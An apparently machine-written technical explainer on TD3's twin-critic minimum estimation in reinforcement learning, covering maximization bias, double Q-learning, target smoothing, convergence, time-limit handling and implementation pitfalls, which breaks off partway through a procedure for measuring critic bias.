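# Twin-critic minimum estimation in TD3: limiting value overestimation, its use for safety costs, and the price of pessimism

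## Why a learned critic overestimates

TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for control problems with continuous actions, such as setting the force of a motor. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced it in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. It trains two neural networks, called critics, to predict how much reward an action will bring. A single critic tends to overestimate the reward for the actions its policy picks, so TD3 learns from the smaller of the two predictions, the twin-critic minimum.

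### Actor, critic and target

A reinforcement learner tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. For example, a small motorised cart on a straight track has to reach a mark and stay there. At each time step, the state s is the cart's position and speed, and the action a is the force of the motor, any number from −1 (full power to the left) to +1 (full power to the right). The reward r is zero when the cart rests on the mark with its motor off, and negative otherwise. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return, a sum of rewards in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; Fujimoto and colleagues set it to 0.99.

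The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. This value is unknown, so the algorithm trains a network, the critic, to predict it. The policy is a second network, the actor, which takes in the state and outputs an action, here a force. Since the critic's prediction varies smoothly with the force, the algorithm can compute which small change in force would raise the prediction and adjust the actor's weights to produce that change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this step, following the critic's gradient with respect to the action, as the core idea of both TD3 and its predecessor DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient).

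The critic needs something to learn from. It could wait for the whole return to come in, but most algorithms use a shortcut, the Bellman equation, by which the value of one step equals its reward plus the discounted value of the next step. Suppose the cart was in state s, applied force a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. Training then moves the prediction for (s,a) toward the target

y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

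where π(s′) is the force the actor would choose in the new state. Building a target from the critic's own prediction in this way is bootstrapping.

The algorithm stores every step (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so it learns off-policy, from data that earlier versions of the actor collected. It computes the target with target networks, which are slowly changing copies of the actor and the critic. Each update to these copies moves their weights a small fraction of the way toward the current weights (0.005 in TD3), so that the target doesn't jump every time the critic changes.

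The reward in this target is measured, but the rest is the critic's prediction for an action that the actor has learned to choose because that prediction was high.

### Maximization bias with a few discrete actions

Overestimation is easiest to see when the learner can list its actions. Q-learning, the classical algorithm for that case, has no actor. It uses the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is the highest prediction over all actions a′ in the next state s′.

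Suppose the cart's motor has just four settings, and all four are equally good in some state. Measured from that common level, each has a true value of 0. Suppose also that the critic's four predictions have independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each prediction is then right on average, but the highest of the four has an expected value of 1.03, according to a University of Washington table of ranked normal values. The figure is 0.56 for two actions and 1.54 for ten. With four actions, a learner that uses the highest prediction therefore overestimates the state's value by about 1 on average, even though no single prediction is biased. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the prize.

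Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this as a prime source of failure when neural networks replaced lookup tables in Q-learning. If Y(a′) is an error with mean zero, then

E[ max (Q(s′,a′) + Y(a′)) ] ≥ max Q(s′,a′).

The left side is the target's average value, and the right side is the value it should have. They also show that, with n actions and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high on average by between 0 and γε(n−1)/(n+1). The excess reaches the upper limit when all actions have the same true value, and it is 0 when the best action is so far ahead that no error can change the order. For four actions, and an ε that gives the errors the same standard deviation as the normal ones above, the upper limit before discounting is 1.04, so the shape of the noise hardly matters here.

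The gap between the actions' values matters much more. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives a machine-replacement problem where the true values of keeping and replacing an engine differ by 0.231. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 inflate the maximum by a negligible 0.00001, but at a standard deviation of 0.5 they inflate it by 0.18, or 79 percent of the gap. For the same reason, Thrun and Schwartz expected a small bias in games, where few moves are good, and a bias near its upper limit in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places. The cart is similar to navigation because forces of 0.50 and 0.51 are nearly the same action.

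Overestimation does not require independent errors, which Thrun and Schwartz assumed while noting that a function approximator's errors generally depend on one another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) derives a lower bound without that assumption. Suppose m actions have equal true value, and the errors in their predicted values sum to zero but are not all zero. If C is the mean squared error, the highest prediction exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m−1)), which is 0.58 for four actions and C = 1. The bound holds whether the errors come from random rewards, too rigid a network or too flexible a one. In one illustration, the paper fits polynomials to exact values at a handful of states. With ten actions, the maximum of the fitted curves is still above the true value almost everywhere.

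More data reduces the bias, but slowly. In *ADDQ*, Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the bias for a small problem with normally distributed rewards. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits per action, so halving it takes four times as many visits.

Overestimation would be harmless if it raised every value by the same amount, because the ranking of the actions would not change. Van Hasselt and colleagues and Döring and colleagues both make this point, and both attribute the harm to overestimation that differs between actions. An action with noisier predictions gains more from the maximum and can overtake an action with less noisy ones. The excess is also not a useful incentive to explore. Some exploration methods deliberately add a bonus to actions whose value is uncertain and withdraw it as the uncertainty falls, whereas maximization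 bias appears after an update, in values the learner now treats as established.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested Q-learning on roulette. The learner could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or walk away with nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a standard schedule of learning rates, Q-learning valued every bet at between 22.63 and 22.67 dollars. A better schedule reduced this to a little under 10 dollars. The overestimation was nearly the same for every bet, so it had little effect on their ranking. But the value of walking away stayed at zero, so the learner chose to keep gambling.

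### Separating the choice from the valuation

Van Hasselt's remedy starts from the observation that the maximum does two jobs with one set of numbers. It selects an action and it supplies that action's value, so an error that causes the selection also enters the valuation. Double Q-learning keeps two tables of predictions, A and B, and assigns each experience at random to one of them. To update table A, it finds the action a* that A rates highest in the next state, and then uses B's value for it:

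y = r + γ Q_B(s′, a*).

Updates to B swap the roles. In the example with four equal settings, A's choice of action is independent of B's error for that action, so the expected value is exactly 0.

When the actions differ in true value, the double estimate is too low on average. Table A sometimes selects an inferior action, and B's unbiased estimate of that action is on average below the best action's value. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate never exceeds the true maximum on average, and is strictly below it whenever A might select an inferior action. The proof assumes that B's estimates are unbiased and independent of A's, which is only approximately true when the tables bootstrap from each other. On roulette, the method converged much faster than Q-learning, with no significant underestimation.

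The 2015 paper applied the idea to DQN (Deep Q-Network), which learns to play Atari video games from the screen image. DQN already keeps a target network, so Double DQN uses the current network to select the action and the target network to value it, with almost no extra computation. Although the Atari games tested are deterministic, which removes one source of error, DQN's final predictions were consistently higher than the returns its final policies earned. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores dropped when the overestimation began. Double DQN's predictions stayed much closer to the actual returns, and its scores were more stable.

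*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimates because its target network is an older copy of the current network and shares most of its errors. The paper's method trains two Q-functions, each bootstrapping from the other. Across 57 Atari games, it overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it on 47.

### Gradient ascent in place of a maximum

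The real cart has a continuous range of forces, and an actor-critic algorithm for it never takes a maximum over them. The target instead contains the critic's prediction for the force the actor outputs, and the actor changes in small steps. The overestimation bias still occurs, and an example with one state is enough to show how.

Put the cart at rest on the mark. The best force is zero, and suppose that the true value of a force a is

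Q(a) = −a².

Suppose the critic has instead learned −a² + ka, where k is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. Its error, ka, averages to zero at every action, so the critic is unbiased in the usual statistical sense.

The actor maximizes the learned curve, so it chooses the peak at a = k/2, which is +0.25 or −0.25. The critic predicts +0.0625 there, but the true value is −0.0625, so it overestimates the chosen action by 0.125 in both cases. That action is also worse than doing nothing, by 0.0625. The errors in the two cases cancel at any fixed action, but the actor moves right when k is positive and left when k is negative, so the error at its chosen action is always positive.

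The overestimate arises even if the actor does not reach the peak. From any starting force, one gradient step of size α leaves an overestimate that averages 0.25α over the two critics, and further steps bring it up to 0.125. At a = 0, both critics predict the value exactly, but their slopes are ±0.5 when they should be zero. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) points out that the whole family of algorithms has this weakness, because training penalises errors in the critic's values but does not directly constrain its gradient with respect to the action, even though the actor follows that gradient.

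The excess in the cart example is k²/2, so doubling the critic's error quadruples it. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) derives a more general bound that also scales with the square of the error. It assumes that the actor samples its actions from a learned distribution and that the critic's errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The overestimation per update is then at most proportional to the largest error variance among the next actions. The bound rises as the actor is optimized further against each version of the critic. This matches the one-state case, where an actor that moves only part of the way to the peak picks up only part of the excess.

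A separate critic would help here, as it did in roulette. If a second critic with its own independent k estimated the value of the force chosen using the first, its prediction would average −0.0625, the correct value. A near-copy with the same k would again predict +0.0625. Fujimoto and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried Double DQN's remedy on an actor-critic algorithm. The actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks stay too similar to give independent estimates, so the remedy brought little improvement.

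### The argument for deterministic policy gradients

Fujimoto and colleagues also gave a general argument. Let Q̂ be the critic's prediction and Q the true value under the current policy. The argument compares two small updates of the actor, both starting from that policy. The algorithm's actual update follows the gradient of Q̂ uphill and yields the policy π_approx. The other update is hypothetical because Q is unknown; it follows the gradient of Q uphill and yields π_true. The gradients are normalised so that both steps have the same length, and all averages are over the states that the current policy visits.

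For a short enough step, no direction raises a function faster than its own gradient. Judged by the critic, then, the step that followed the critic does at least as well as the other:

E[Q̂(s, π_approx(s))] ≥ E[Q̂(s, π_true(s))].

The same reasoning applied to the true values gives

E[Q(s, π_true(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, π_approx(s))].

To connect the two lines the argument needs an assumption, namely that the critic does not, on average, underestimate the truly improved policy:

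E[Q̂(s, π_true(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, π_true(s))].

Chaining the three inequalities gives the result:

E[Q̂(s, π_approx(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, π_approx(s))].

The critic's average prediction for the actor's new actions is at least as high as their true value.

Equal step lengths matter here because, without them, a critic with a shallow slope would produce a short step, which could raise the critic's own estimate less than a long step in the true direction would. For ordinary gradients, Fujimoto and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition, that the critic must be exactly right on average for the current policy and for policies some way along the true direction of improvement.

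The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about π_true, which can fail. If the cart's actor starts at a force of 0.4 with the critic whose k is −0.5, the critic predicts −0.36 where the truth is −0.16. It also undervalues slightly smaller forces, so both the assumption and the conclusion fail. The prediction exceeds the truth only after the actor has moved left past zero, on its way to −0.25. Averaged over both critics, the assumption does hold, with equality. The theorem therefore covers critics whose initial estimates are accurate or too high on average, but not a critic that underestimates throughout.

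The argument also doesn't establish the size of the bias. Its inequalities all allow equality, so the excess could be zero, and Fujimoto and colleagues grant that it may be minimal in any one update. The critic is also held fixed, and Q is the value under the old policy, so the comparison covers only taking the new action once and then reverting to the old behaviour. Experiments are needed to show whether the excess persists once the critic trains on the new actions, and whether it builds up over a million updates. Fujimoto and colleagues did measure a clear overestimation in DDPG.

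### How bootstrapping spreads the error

A small excess per update would be tolerable if it stayed small. Bootstrapping is what makes it grow. After any amount of training the critic fails to satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, and a residual δ remains at each state and action:

Q̂(s,a) = r + γ E[Q̂(s′,a′)] − δ(s,a).

The prediction on the right has a residual of its own, and so does the one behind it. Substituting repeatedly, Fujimoto and colleagues arrived at

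Q̂(s_t, a_t) = E[ Σ γ^(i−t) (r_i − δ_i) ],

with the sum running over all later steps i. The critic therefore predicts the return minus a discounted sum of every residual downstream. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding identity and stresses that it is exact, for any critic at any point in training.

The total error depends on whether the residuals cancel. With γ = 0.99, if the residuals are independent and average zero, the total has about seven times the standard deviation of a single residual. If the residual is constant, the total is 1/(1−γ) = 100 times its size. If each step of the cart's path contributed the 0.125 from the one-state example, the critic would overestimate the return by 12.5, in a task where no return can exceed zero. An actor trained to maximise predictions pushes the total toward the constant case, because it steers the cart to actions whose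 downstream residuals happen to sum to a positive error.

Thrun and Schwartz calculated when such a build-up should make Q-learning fail. In a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, correct values rise with each step along the best path, and the learner follows that rise to the goal. If every update is too high by c, the values level off or fall along the path once the discount factor γ exceeds 1/(1+c). For five actions and errors of up to 0.1 in either direction, the limit is 0.94. In their simulation of a robot driving around an obstacle, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

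The error grows and also spreads to other states. Because the replay buffer links many earlier states to the same later one, a single overvalued region raises the targets of all the states that lead into it. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that this passes wrong information backward about which states are better than others. The cart may learn to head for a stretch of track merely because the critic overestimates its value.

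Using more recorded rewards in each target shortens the chain of estimates. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) analyses a critic that values a block of h actions at once, which lowers the multiplier from 1/(1−γ) to 1/(1−γ^h). For blocks of five and γ = 0.99, it falls from 100 to about 20. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* shows that longer targets bias an ordinary critic toward the value of older behaviour, because the recorded actions in them come from that behaviour. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that, when learning from fixed datasets, larger models and lower learning rates did little or nothing to reduce the accumulated error.

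The actor and the critic can also worsen each other's errors. If the critic overrates a poor action, the actor moves toward it, and the next targets then rely on the critic's estimate for that same action. Fujimoto and colleagues separated the actor's contribution from the critic's on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by comparing a frozen policy with a learning one while varying how fast the target networks followed the current ones. With the policy frozen, the value estimates fluctuated but settled at similar values, even when the target network copied the critic at every update. When the actor learned from those estimates, fast-moving target networks caused the estimates to diverge.

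## Building the TD3 target from two critics

TD3 keeps the actor, replay buffer and target networks of its predecessor, DDPG, and makes three changes. It trains two critics and builds the target from the smaller of their predictions, adds noise to the action used in the target, and updates the actor less often than the critics. Fujimoto and colleagues call the two-critic part clipped double Q-learning, and it can replace the critic in any actor-critic method.

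### The training loop

The algorithm holds six networks. The actor π and the critics Q₁ and Q₂ learn directly, each from its own random starting weights. Their target networks π′, Q₁′ and Q₂′ start as exact copies. Every time step then runs as follows:

1. The actor picks an action for the current state. The algorithm adds random noise to it, so that the cart also tries forces near the actor's choice, and stores the resulting step (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer.
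2. It draws a random batch of 100 stored steps.
3. For each of them, the target actor computes an action for the next state, π′(s′).
4. The algorithm adds fresh noise ε to this action, after clipping the noise to a small range.
5. Both target critics predict the value of the same noisy action, and the smaller prediction goes into the target.
6. Both critics take one gradient step toward that target.
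7. On every second time step, the actor takes a gradient step that raises Q₁'s prediction for its actions, and all three target networks move slightly toward the networks they copy.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

ã = π′(s′) + ε, with ε ~ clip(N(0, σ), −c, c)

y = r + γ min( Q₁′(s′, ã), Q₂′(s′, ã) ).

Each critic then minimises the average of (Q(s,a) − y)² over the batch.

In the original experiments, the noise in the target has a standard deviation σ of 0.2 and a clipping limit c of 0.5. The actor updates once per d = 2 critic updates, and the target networks move by a fraction τ = 0.005. At that rate, a target network takes 138 updates, or about 277 time steps, to cover half the distance to a fixed set of weights. The separate exploration noise in step 1 has a standard deviation of 0.1. Training begins with purely random actions, for 10,000 steps on some tasks and 1,000 on others, so that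 the first data do not depend on the actor's starting weights.

These settings are still in use. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains a simulated underwater robot to follow pipelines, clips the noise at 0.5, updates the actor every second step and trains it on Q₁ alone. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger have adjusted some settings in their published code since the 2018 results, so running it now may not reproduce those results exactly. The learning curves they distribute with the code are still the original ones.

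The target update rate is easy to get backwards. OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG*, a guide with code for practitioners, sets a parameter called polyak, the weight kept on the old target network, to 0.995. Entering 0.005 instead would make the target networks almost identical to the current ones at every update, which is close to the setting in which the value estimates on Hopper diverged.

### One update in numbers

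The cart's values can't exceed zero, so a better example is a walking robot that earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright. With γ = 0.99, a robot that never falls has a value of 100, and one that will fall after about 69 more steps has a value of 50.

Suppose the robot has just earned r = 1, and the target critics predict 52 and 48 for the next state and action. The target is

y = 1 + 0.99 × 48 = 48.52.

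The higher critic alone would have given 52.48.

Suppose the current critics predict 51 (Q₁) and 47 (Q₂) for the stored state and action. Q₁ is 2.48 above the target and moves down, while Q₂ is 1.52 below it and moves up. If one update closes a tenth of each distance, the new predictions are 50.75 and 47.15, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 3.6. Taking the minimum therefore pulls both critics toward a number near the lower of the two target predictions, so an update can raise a prediction as well as lower it. With 52.48 as the target, both critics would have moved up.

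In a real network the movement is less regular, because all 100 steps in the batch share the same weights and each step affects the update to those weights.

### Why the smaller of the two

Fujimoto and colleagues arrived at the minimum after trying two more direct adaptations of double Q-learning. The one modelled on Double DQN lets the current actor choose the next action and the target critic value it:

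y = r + γ Q′(s′, π(s′)).

This is the remedy that failed because the current and target networks were too alike, and it overestimated about as much as DDPG.

The other adaptation goes back to van Hasselt's original scheme. It trains two actors, π₁ on Q₁ and π₂ on Q₂, and each critic learns from the other's valuation:

y₁ = r + γ Q₂′(s′, π₁(s′))

y₂ = r + γ Q₁′(s′, π₂(s′)).

Both critics learn from the same replay buffer, and each one's targets contain the other's predictions, so an error in Q₂ passes into Q₁ and later returns. Q₂'s errors are therefore related to π₁'s choices, which they would not be if the critics were independent. This version still overestimated, but less than DDPG.

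The remaining errors include some that the algorithm can recognise. Since π₁ seeks out actions that Q₁ rates highly, Q₁'s prediction for those actions is generally too high. Where Q₂ rates such an action higher still, Q₂ is probably even further off. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore treat Q₁ as an approximate upper bound and cap Q₂ at it, which is the same as taking the minimum:

y₁ = r + γ min( Q₁′(s′, π₁(s′)), Q₂′(s′, π₁(s′)) ).

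Because of the cap, this target never exceeds the one Q₁ alone would have given. To save computation, TD3 then drops π₂ and trains both critics on y₁. The update is the same as with a single critic unless Q₂ is below Q₁, in which case the target falls, as it would in double Q-learning.

Capping Q₂ at Q₁'s prediction can make the value estimate too low on average, as the example of the cart at rest on its mark shows. Let Q₁ be the earlier curve −a² + ka with k = +0.5. The actor then settles at a = 0.25, where Q₁ predicts +0.0625 but the true value is −0.0625. If Q₂'s k is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, Q₂ never exceeds Q₁ at that force, so the cap has no effect and the minimum is correct on average. A noisier Q₂, with k equally likely to be +1 or −1, predicts +0.1875 or −0.3125. These predictions also average to the true value, but the cap lowers the first to +0.0625 and leaves the second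 unchanged. The average falls to −0.125, which is 0.0625 too low.

Fujimoto and colleagues accept this underestimation because the actor avoids undervalued actions and so doesn't spread their values. They didn't settle for an unbiased estimate because one with high variance is still much too high in some parts of the state space, and the policy can go wrong there.

Taking the minimum also penalises uncertainty, which Fujimoto et al. describe as a secondary benefit. For two independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller averages −0.56 and the larger +0.56. With a standard deviation of 4, the smaller averages −2.26. If two next states are equally good, TD3 therefore gives a lower value to the one where its critics' errors vary more, and the actor learns to favour actions that lead to the other.

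Taking the minimum works only for errors the critics do not share. If the true value in the robot example were 40 and the critics predicted 52 and 48, the minimum would still be 8 too high.

### What delay and smoothing add

Delaying the actor's updates lets the critics reduce their errors before those errors affect the policy. The actor makes half as many updates, but each one uses a critic with lower variance. OpenAI gives the related reason that each policy change also shifts the target, so less frequent changes reduce the resulting swings.

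Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce the accumulated error further. They used d = 2 because TD3 trains its critics only once per time step, and an actor with too few updates would learn very little. Other descriptions of TD3 are less strict about the delay; *Reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the example of updating the actor every five learning steps. The delay also applies to the target networks, which is easy to miss when reimplementing the algorithm.

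Target smoothing reduces the effect of narrow peaks in the critics' estimates. A deterministic actor outputs one force per state, so without noise the target depends on the critics' predictions at a single point. Suppose both critics overrate a band of forces 0.05 wide by 1, and the actor's output lies in the middle of it. The target is too high by γ. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, only about one draw in ten lands inside the band, so the average excess drops to about 0.1γ. Taking the minimum would not have helped, because both critics have the same peak. TD3 draws one noise value for each stored step, so the averaging happens over many batches.

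The critics therefore learn the value of a slightly noisy policy instead of the actor's own. In the one-state cart example, this lowers every value by the variance of the noise, about 0.04, without changing the best force. In tasks where a small error leads to failure, the noise can change which action is best. Fujimoto and colleagues compare smoothing with SARSA, an older algorithm that learns the values of the actions its policy actually takes, including exploratory ones. Policies learned this way tend to be safer, because actions that tolerate a disturbance receive higher values.

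### Convergence in finite tables

The 2018 paper also proves that a version of clipped double Q-learning without neural networks converges to the optimal values. This version keeps two tables, A and B, with one entry for each state and action. After each step it finds the action a* that A rates highest in the next state and computes

y = r + γ min( Q_A(s′,a*), Q_B(s′,a*) ).

It then moves the entries for (s,a) in both tables a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way toward y. The conditions for convergence are much the same as for ordinary Q-learning. There are finitely many states and actions, the learner visits each state-action pair infinitely often, γ is below 1, and the rewards have finite variance. The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

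The proof splits the target into the ordinary Q-learning target for table A and a correction,

c = γ [ min( Q_A(s′,a*), Q_B(s′,a*) ) − Q_A(s′,a*) ],

which is either zero or negative. For the Q-learning part, the expected error of the target is at most γ times the largest error now in the table, so the errors shrink over time. A known result on such processes still holds if the correction fades to zero.

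It remains to show that it does. The correction is never larger than the gap between the two tables at (s′,a*). Both tables move toward the same y, so y cancels when one update is subtracted from the other:

Q_B − Q_A ← (1 − α)(Q_B − Q_A).

With α = 0.1, a gap of 4 falls to 3.6 after one update and to below 0.4 after 22. As the gap closes, taking the minimum stops making a difference, and the algorithm becomes ordinary Q-learning.

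The theorem guarantees convergence in the limit but doesn't bound the bias before then. Ordinary Q-learning also converges, yet a Q-learning agent kept gambling in van Hasselt's roulette experiment. If both tables start at zero, the gap between them stays zero and the algorithm is identical to Q-learning, including its overestimation.

The tables also learn from the same rewards, so a reward that is high by chance raises both estimates, and taking the minimum can't remove the error. Double Q-learning avoids this by updating only one table per step. Fujimoto and colleagues note that their proof extends to that scheme, but they update both estimates because they are more concerned with errors from function approximation than with random rewards.

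With neural networks, the cancellation no longer closes the gap everywhere. An update for one state and action changes the predictions for others, and networks with different weights generalise differently. The target also requires a prediction for the actor's next action, which may not be in the replay buffer. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, analysed this for extremely wide networks that learn from a fixed dataset. In their model, the critics disagree about next actions only because they started from different weights, and the disagreement comes from the part of their initial predictions that training does not overwrite.

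Their main result is an objection to the shared target. They compared two ways of making a group of critics pessimistic. With independent targets, each critic bootstraps from its own predictions, and the algorithm subtracts the critics' standard deviation from their mean only after training. With shared targets, the algorithm does this subtraction during training and uses the result in the target for every critic. For two critics, the subtraction gives the smaller estimate. For example, 52 and 48 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, which gives 48.

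Bootstrapping passes the subtractions from state to state, with weights that reflect how strongly training on one action moves the prediction for another. Some of these weights can be negative, which can turn a subtraction into a bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems with linear critics, and shared targets produced such a bonus in 221 of them. Independent targets can't produce one. The result shows that a shared minimum doesn't always yield a pessimistic critic, but the problems had random transitions and a discount factor of only 0.5, so the figure doesn't indicate how often this happens in TD3.

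### Terminations and time limits

A TD3 program can handle the end of an episode incorrectly and still run. When the walking robot falls, there is no future reward to predict, so the target is r alone. But simulators also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000, even if the robot could have kept walking. In that case, the target should still include the critics' prediction for the next state. Fujimoto and colleagues set the future value to zero only when the robot reaches a failure state before the time limit.

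The error is large enough to matter. Take a robot that never falls, whose true value is 100. If the program treats the time limit as a fall, one step in 1,000 has a target of 1. The critic doesn't see the clock and can't tell these steps from any others, so it learns an average value V that satisfies

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V.

The solution is 91, or 67 with episodes of 200 steps. The twin-critic minimum does not cause this underestimation, but someone who compares predictions with returns could easily think it does.

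Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the correct rule with PPO, a different learning algorithm. The Hopper robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, although its training episodes lasted only 200. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from bootstrapping at the time limit, especially on the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more easily.

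The mistake spread partly because of a software interface. Gym, a widely used collection of simulated tasks, returned a single flag, "done", for both true endings and time limits, and the formula in OpenAI's guide multiplies the next value by one minus such a flag. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why newer versions return two flags, "terminated" for a true ending and "truncated" for a time limit. In July 2022, the foundation checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one handled the difference correctly. The foundation's *Handling Time Limits* fixes the mistake by multiplying the next value by one minus "terminated".

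Some programs that run several simulations at once restart a finished episode within the same step, so the observation they return belongs to the new episode. The target needs the last observation of the old episode, which is then in a separate field called "final_obs", according to the Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive*.

Some tasks end at a fixed time, and the target for their final step should contain no future value. The remaining time must then be part of the state. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a jump that earns a reward of 1 but leads into a trap where every step gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, which an agent can't learn if it doesn't observe the remaining time.

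### Impossible actions and mismatched shapes

The noise in the target can produce an action that doesn't exist. If the target actor outputs 0.95 for the cart's motor and the noise is +0.3, the sum is 1.25, which is beyond full power. No stored step contains such a force, so the critics can only extrapolate. The sum therefore needs a clip of its own:

ã = clip( π′(s′) + ε, lowest valid action, highest valid action ).

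Fujimoto and colleagues do this, but they mention it only in an appendix, and the algorithm listing in the main text clips only the noise. The noise is also sized for actions between about −1 and +1. For a motor that ranges from −10 to +10, a standard deviation of 0.2 would smooth very little.

OpenAI's guide also marks it as critical that the critics return a flat list of predictions. If a critic returns a column of 100 numbers and the targets form a flat list of 100, common numerical libraries expand their difference into a table with 10,000 entries. Training then effectively pushes each prediction toward the average of all 100 targets. The program shows no error, and the loss may still fall.

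### Keeping the critics different

TD3's two critics have the same architecture and learn from the same batches and targets, so they differ only in their starting weights. If a programmer creates the second critic by copying the first, both receive identical updates and remain identical, and taking the minimum has no effect. For this reason, *Reinforcement learning* describes starting weights that are as different as possible. Recording the average difference between the two predictions during training is a simple way to check for this problem. If the difference is exactly zero, the program effectively has only one critic.

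Initialization code from other two-critic algorithms can be wrong for TD3. In the deep version of double Q-learning that Nagarajan and colleagues tested on Atari games, both Q-functions deliberately start from identical weights and drift apart because each learns from different batches and targets. TD3 trains both critics on the same batches and targets, so critics that start identical would stay identical.

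The shared target also tends to make the two critics more alike. *Bag of Policies for Distributional Deep Exploration* (2023) trained a group of policies and critics to explore more widely, and the differences between the policies collapsed when the critics shared their targets. *Decorrelated Double Q-learning* (2020) tries to counter this problem in TD3 by adding a loss term that penalises correlation between the two critics.

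Letting the critics share their lower layers saves computation but leaves fewer weights that can differ between them. Nagarajan and colleagues use one network with two outputs, which made training 11 percent slower than Double DQN, while two separate networks made it 25 percent slower. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) finds that shared layers reduce diversity, but suggests that they also improve what the network learns about its inputs, because it has to predict several value functions at once. TD3 would probably benefit less from this improvement, since both its critics predict the value of the same policy.

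The most direct evidence favours separate networks. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared them on fixed datasets with several designs that use less compute, which were competitive on simple tasks but failed on harder ones. However, their method gives each critic its own target, and learning from fixed data relies more on the critics' disagreement than TD3 does, because the learner can't try an action to see whether it is overrated. Separate networks are still the safer default in TD3, and the original design uses them.

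### The minimum in the actor's loss

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a closely related algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues developed at about the same time. Its actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the objective adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random that distribution is. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) adopts the twin-critic minimum and credits Fujimoto and colleagues for it. In the later version of the algorithm, the target is

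y = r + γ [ min( Q₁′(s′,a′), Q₂′(s′,a′) ) − κ log π(a′|s′) ],

where κ is the weight on entropy and a′ is a random action from the current actor. SAC therefore has no target actor. It also needs no added smoothing noise because, as OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic* points out, the randomness of the policy has a similar effect.

SAC also uses the minimum when it trains the actor. TD3's actor follows the gradient of Q₁ alone, whereas SAC's actor follows the gradient of whichever critic predicts the lower value for the action, together with the entropy bonus. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) reports that SAC could learn difficult tasks with a single critic, including control of a humanoid with 21 action dimensions, but that a second critic made training significantly faster. That comparison adds the second critic to both the target and the actor update, so it doesn't show which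 use matters more.

The cart at rest on its mark shows how they differ. Suppose Q₁ has learned −a² + 0.5a and Q₂ has learned −a² − 0.5a. TD3's actor goes to the peak of Q₁ at a = 0.25. An actor that maximises the smaller prediction sees the curve

−a² − 0.5|a|,

which peaks at zero, the best force. If the two critics have the same error, the second critic makes no difference and both actors go to the same wrong force. With k equal to +0.5 or −0.5 at random for each critic, the actor that uses the minimum loses half as much reward on average as TD3's.

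An actor that maximises the minimum, however, gives less cautious predictions. In this example, TD3's minimum is correct on average because Q₂ plays no part in choosing the action. When the actor maximises the minimum, both critics influence the choice. They then overestimate by 0.125 when their errors agree and are exact when their errors differ, so the average overestimate is 0.0625. The example leaves out entropy and covers only one state, but it shows why a programmer converting SAC code to TD3 should check the actor's loss as well as the target.

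*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared versions of the actor's loss, using fixed datasets and more than two critics. Taking the minimum across the critics worked best, and taking the mean gave reasonable results. The critics had already learned from pessimistic targets, which left fewer overrated actions for the actor to find.

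## Measuring a critic's bias, and what the first TD3 tests showed

A critic is biased if its predictions differ on average from the returns its policy earns. In a simulator, a developer can check this by running the policy and adding up the rewards. But several ordinary details of a TD3 or SAC program can make an accurate critic look biased or a biased one look accurate.

### The procedure

For a state s and an action a, the bias is

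bias(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Q^π(s,a),

where Q̂ is the critic's prediction and Q^π is the expected return under the current policy π. The discounted return of a single run of the policy, called a rollout, is an unbiased estimate of Q^π, as *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) notes. The check freezes the networks and then runs as follows:

1. Draw a sample of states.
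2. In each state, compute the actor's action without exploration noise and record the critic's prediction for it.
3. Put the simulator in that state, take the action, and keep following the frozen policy.
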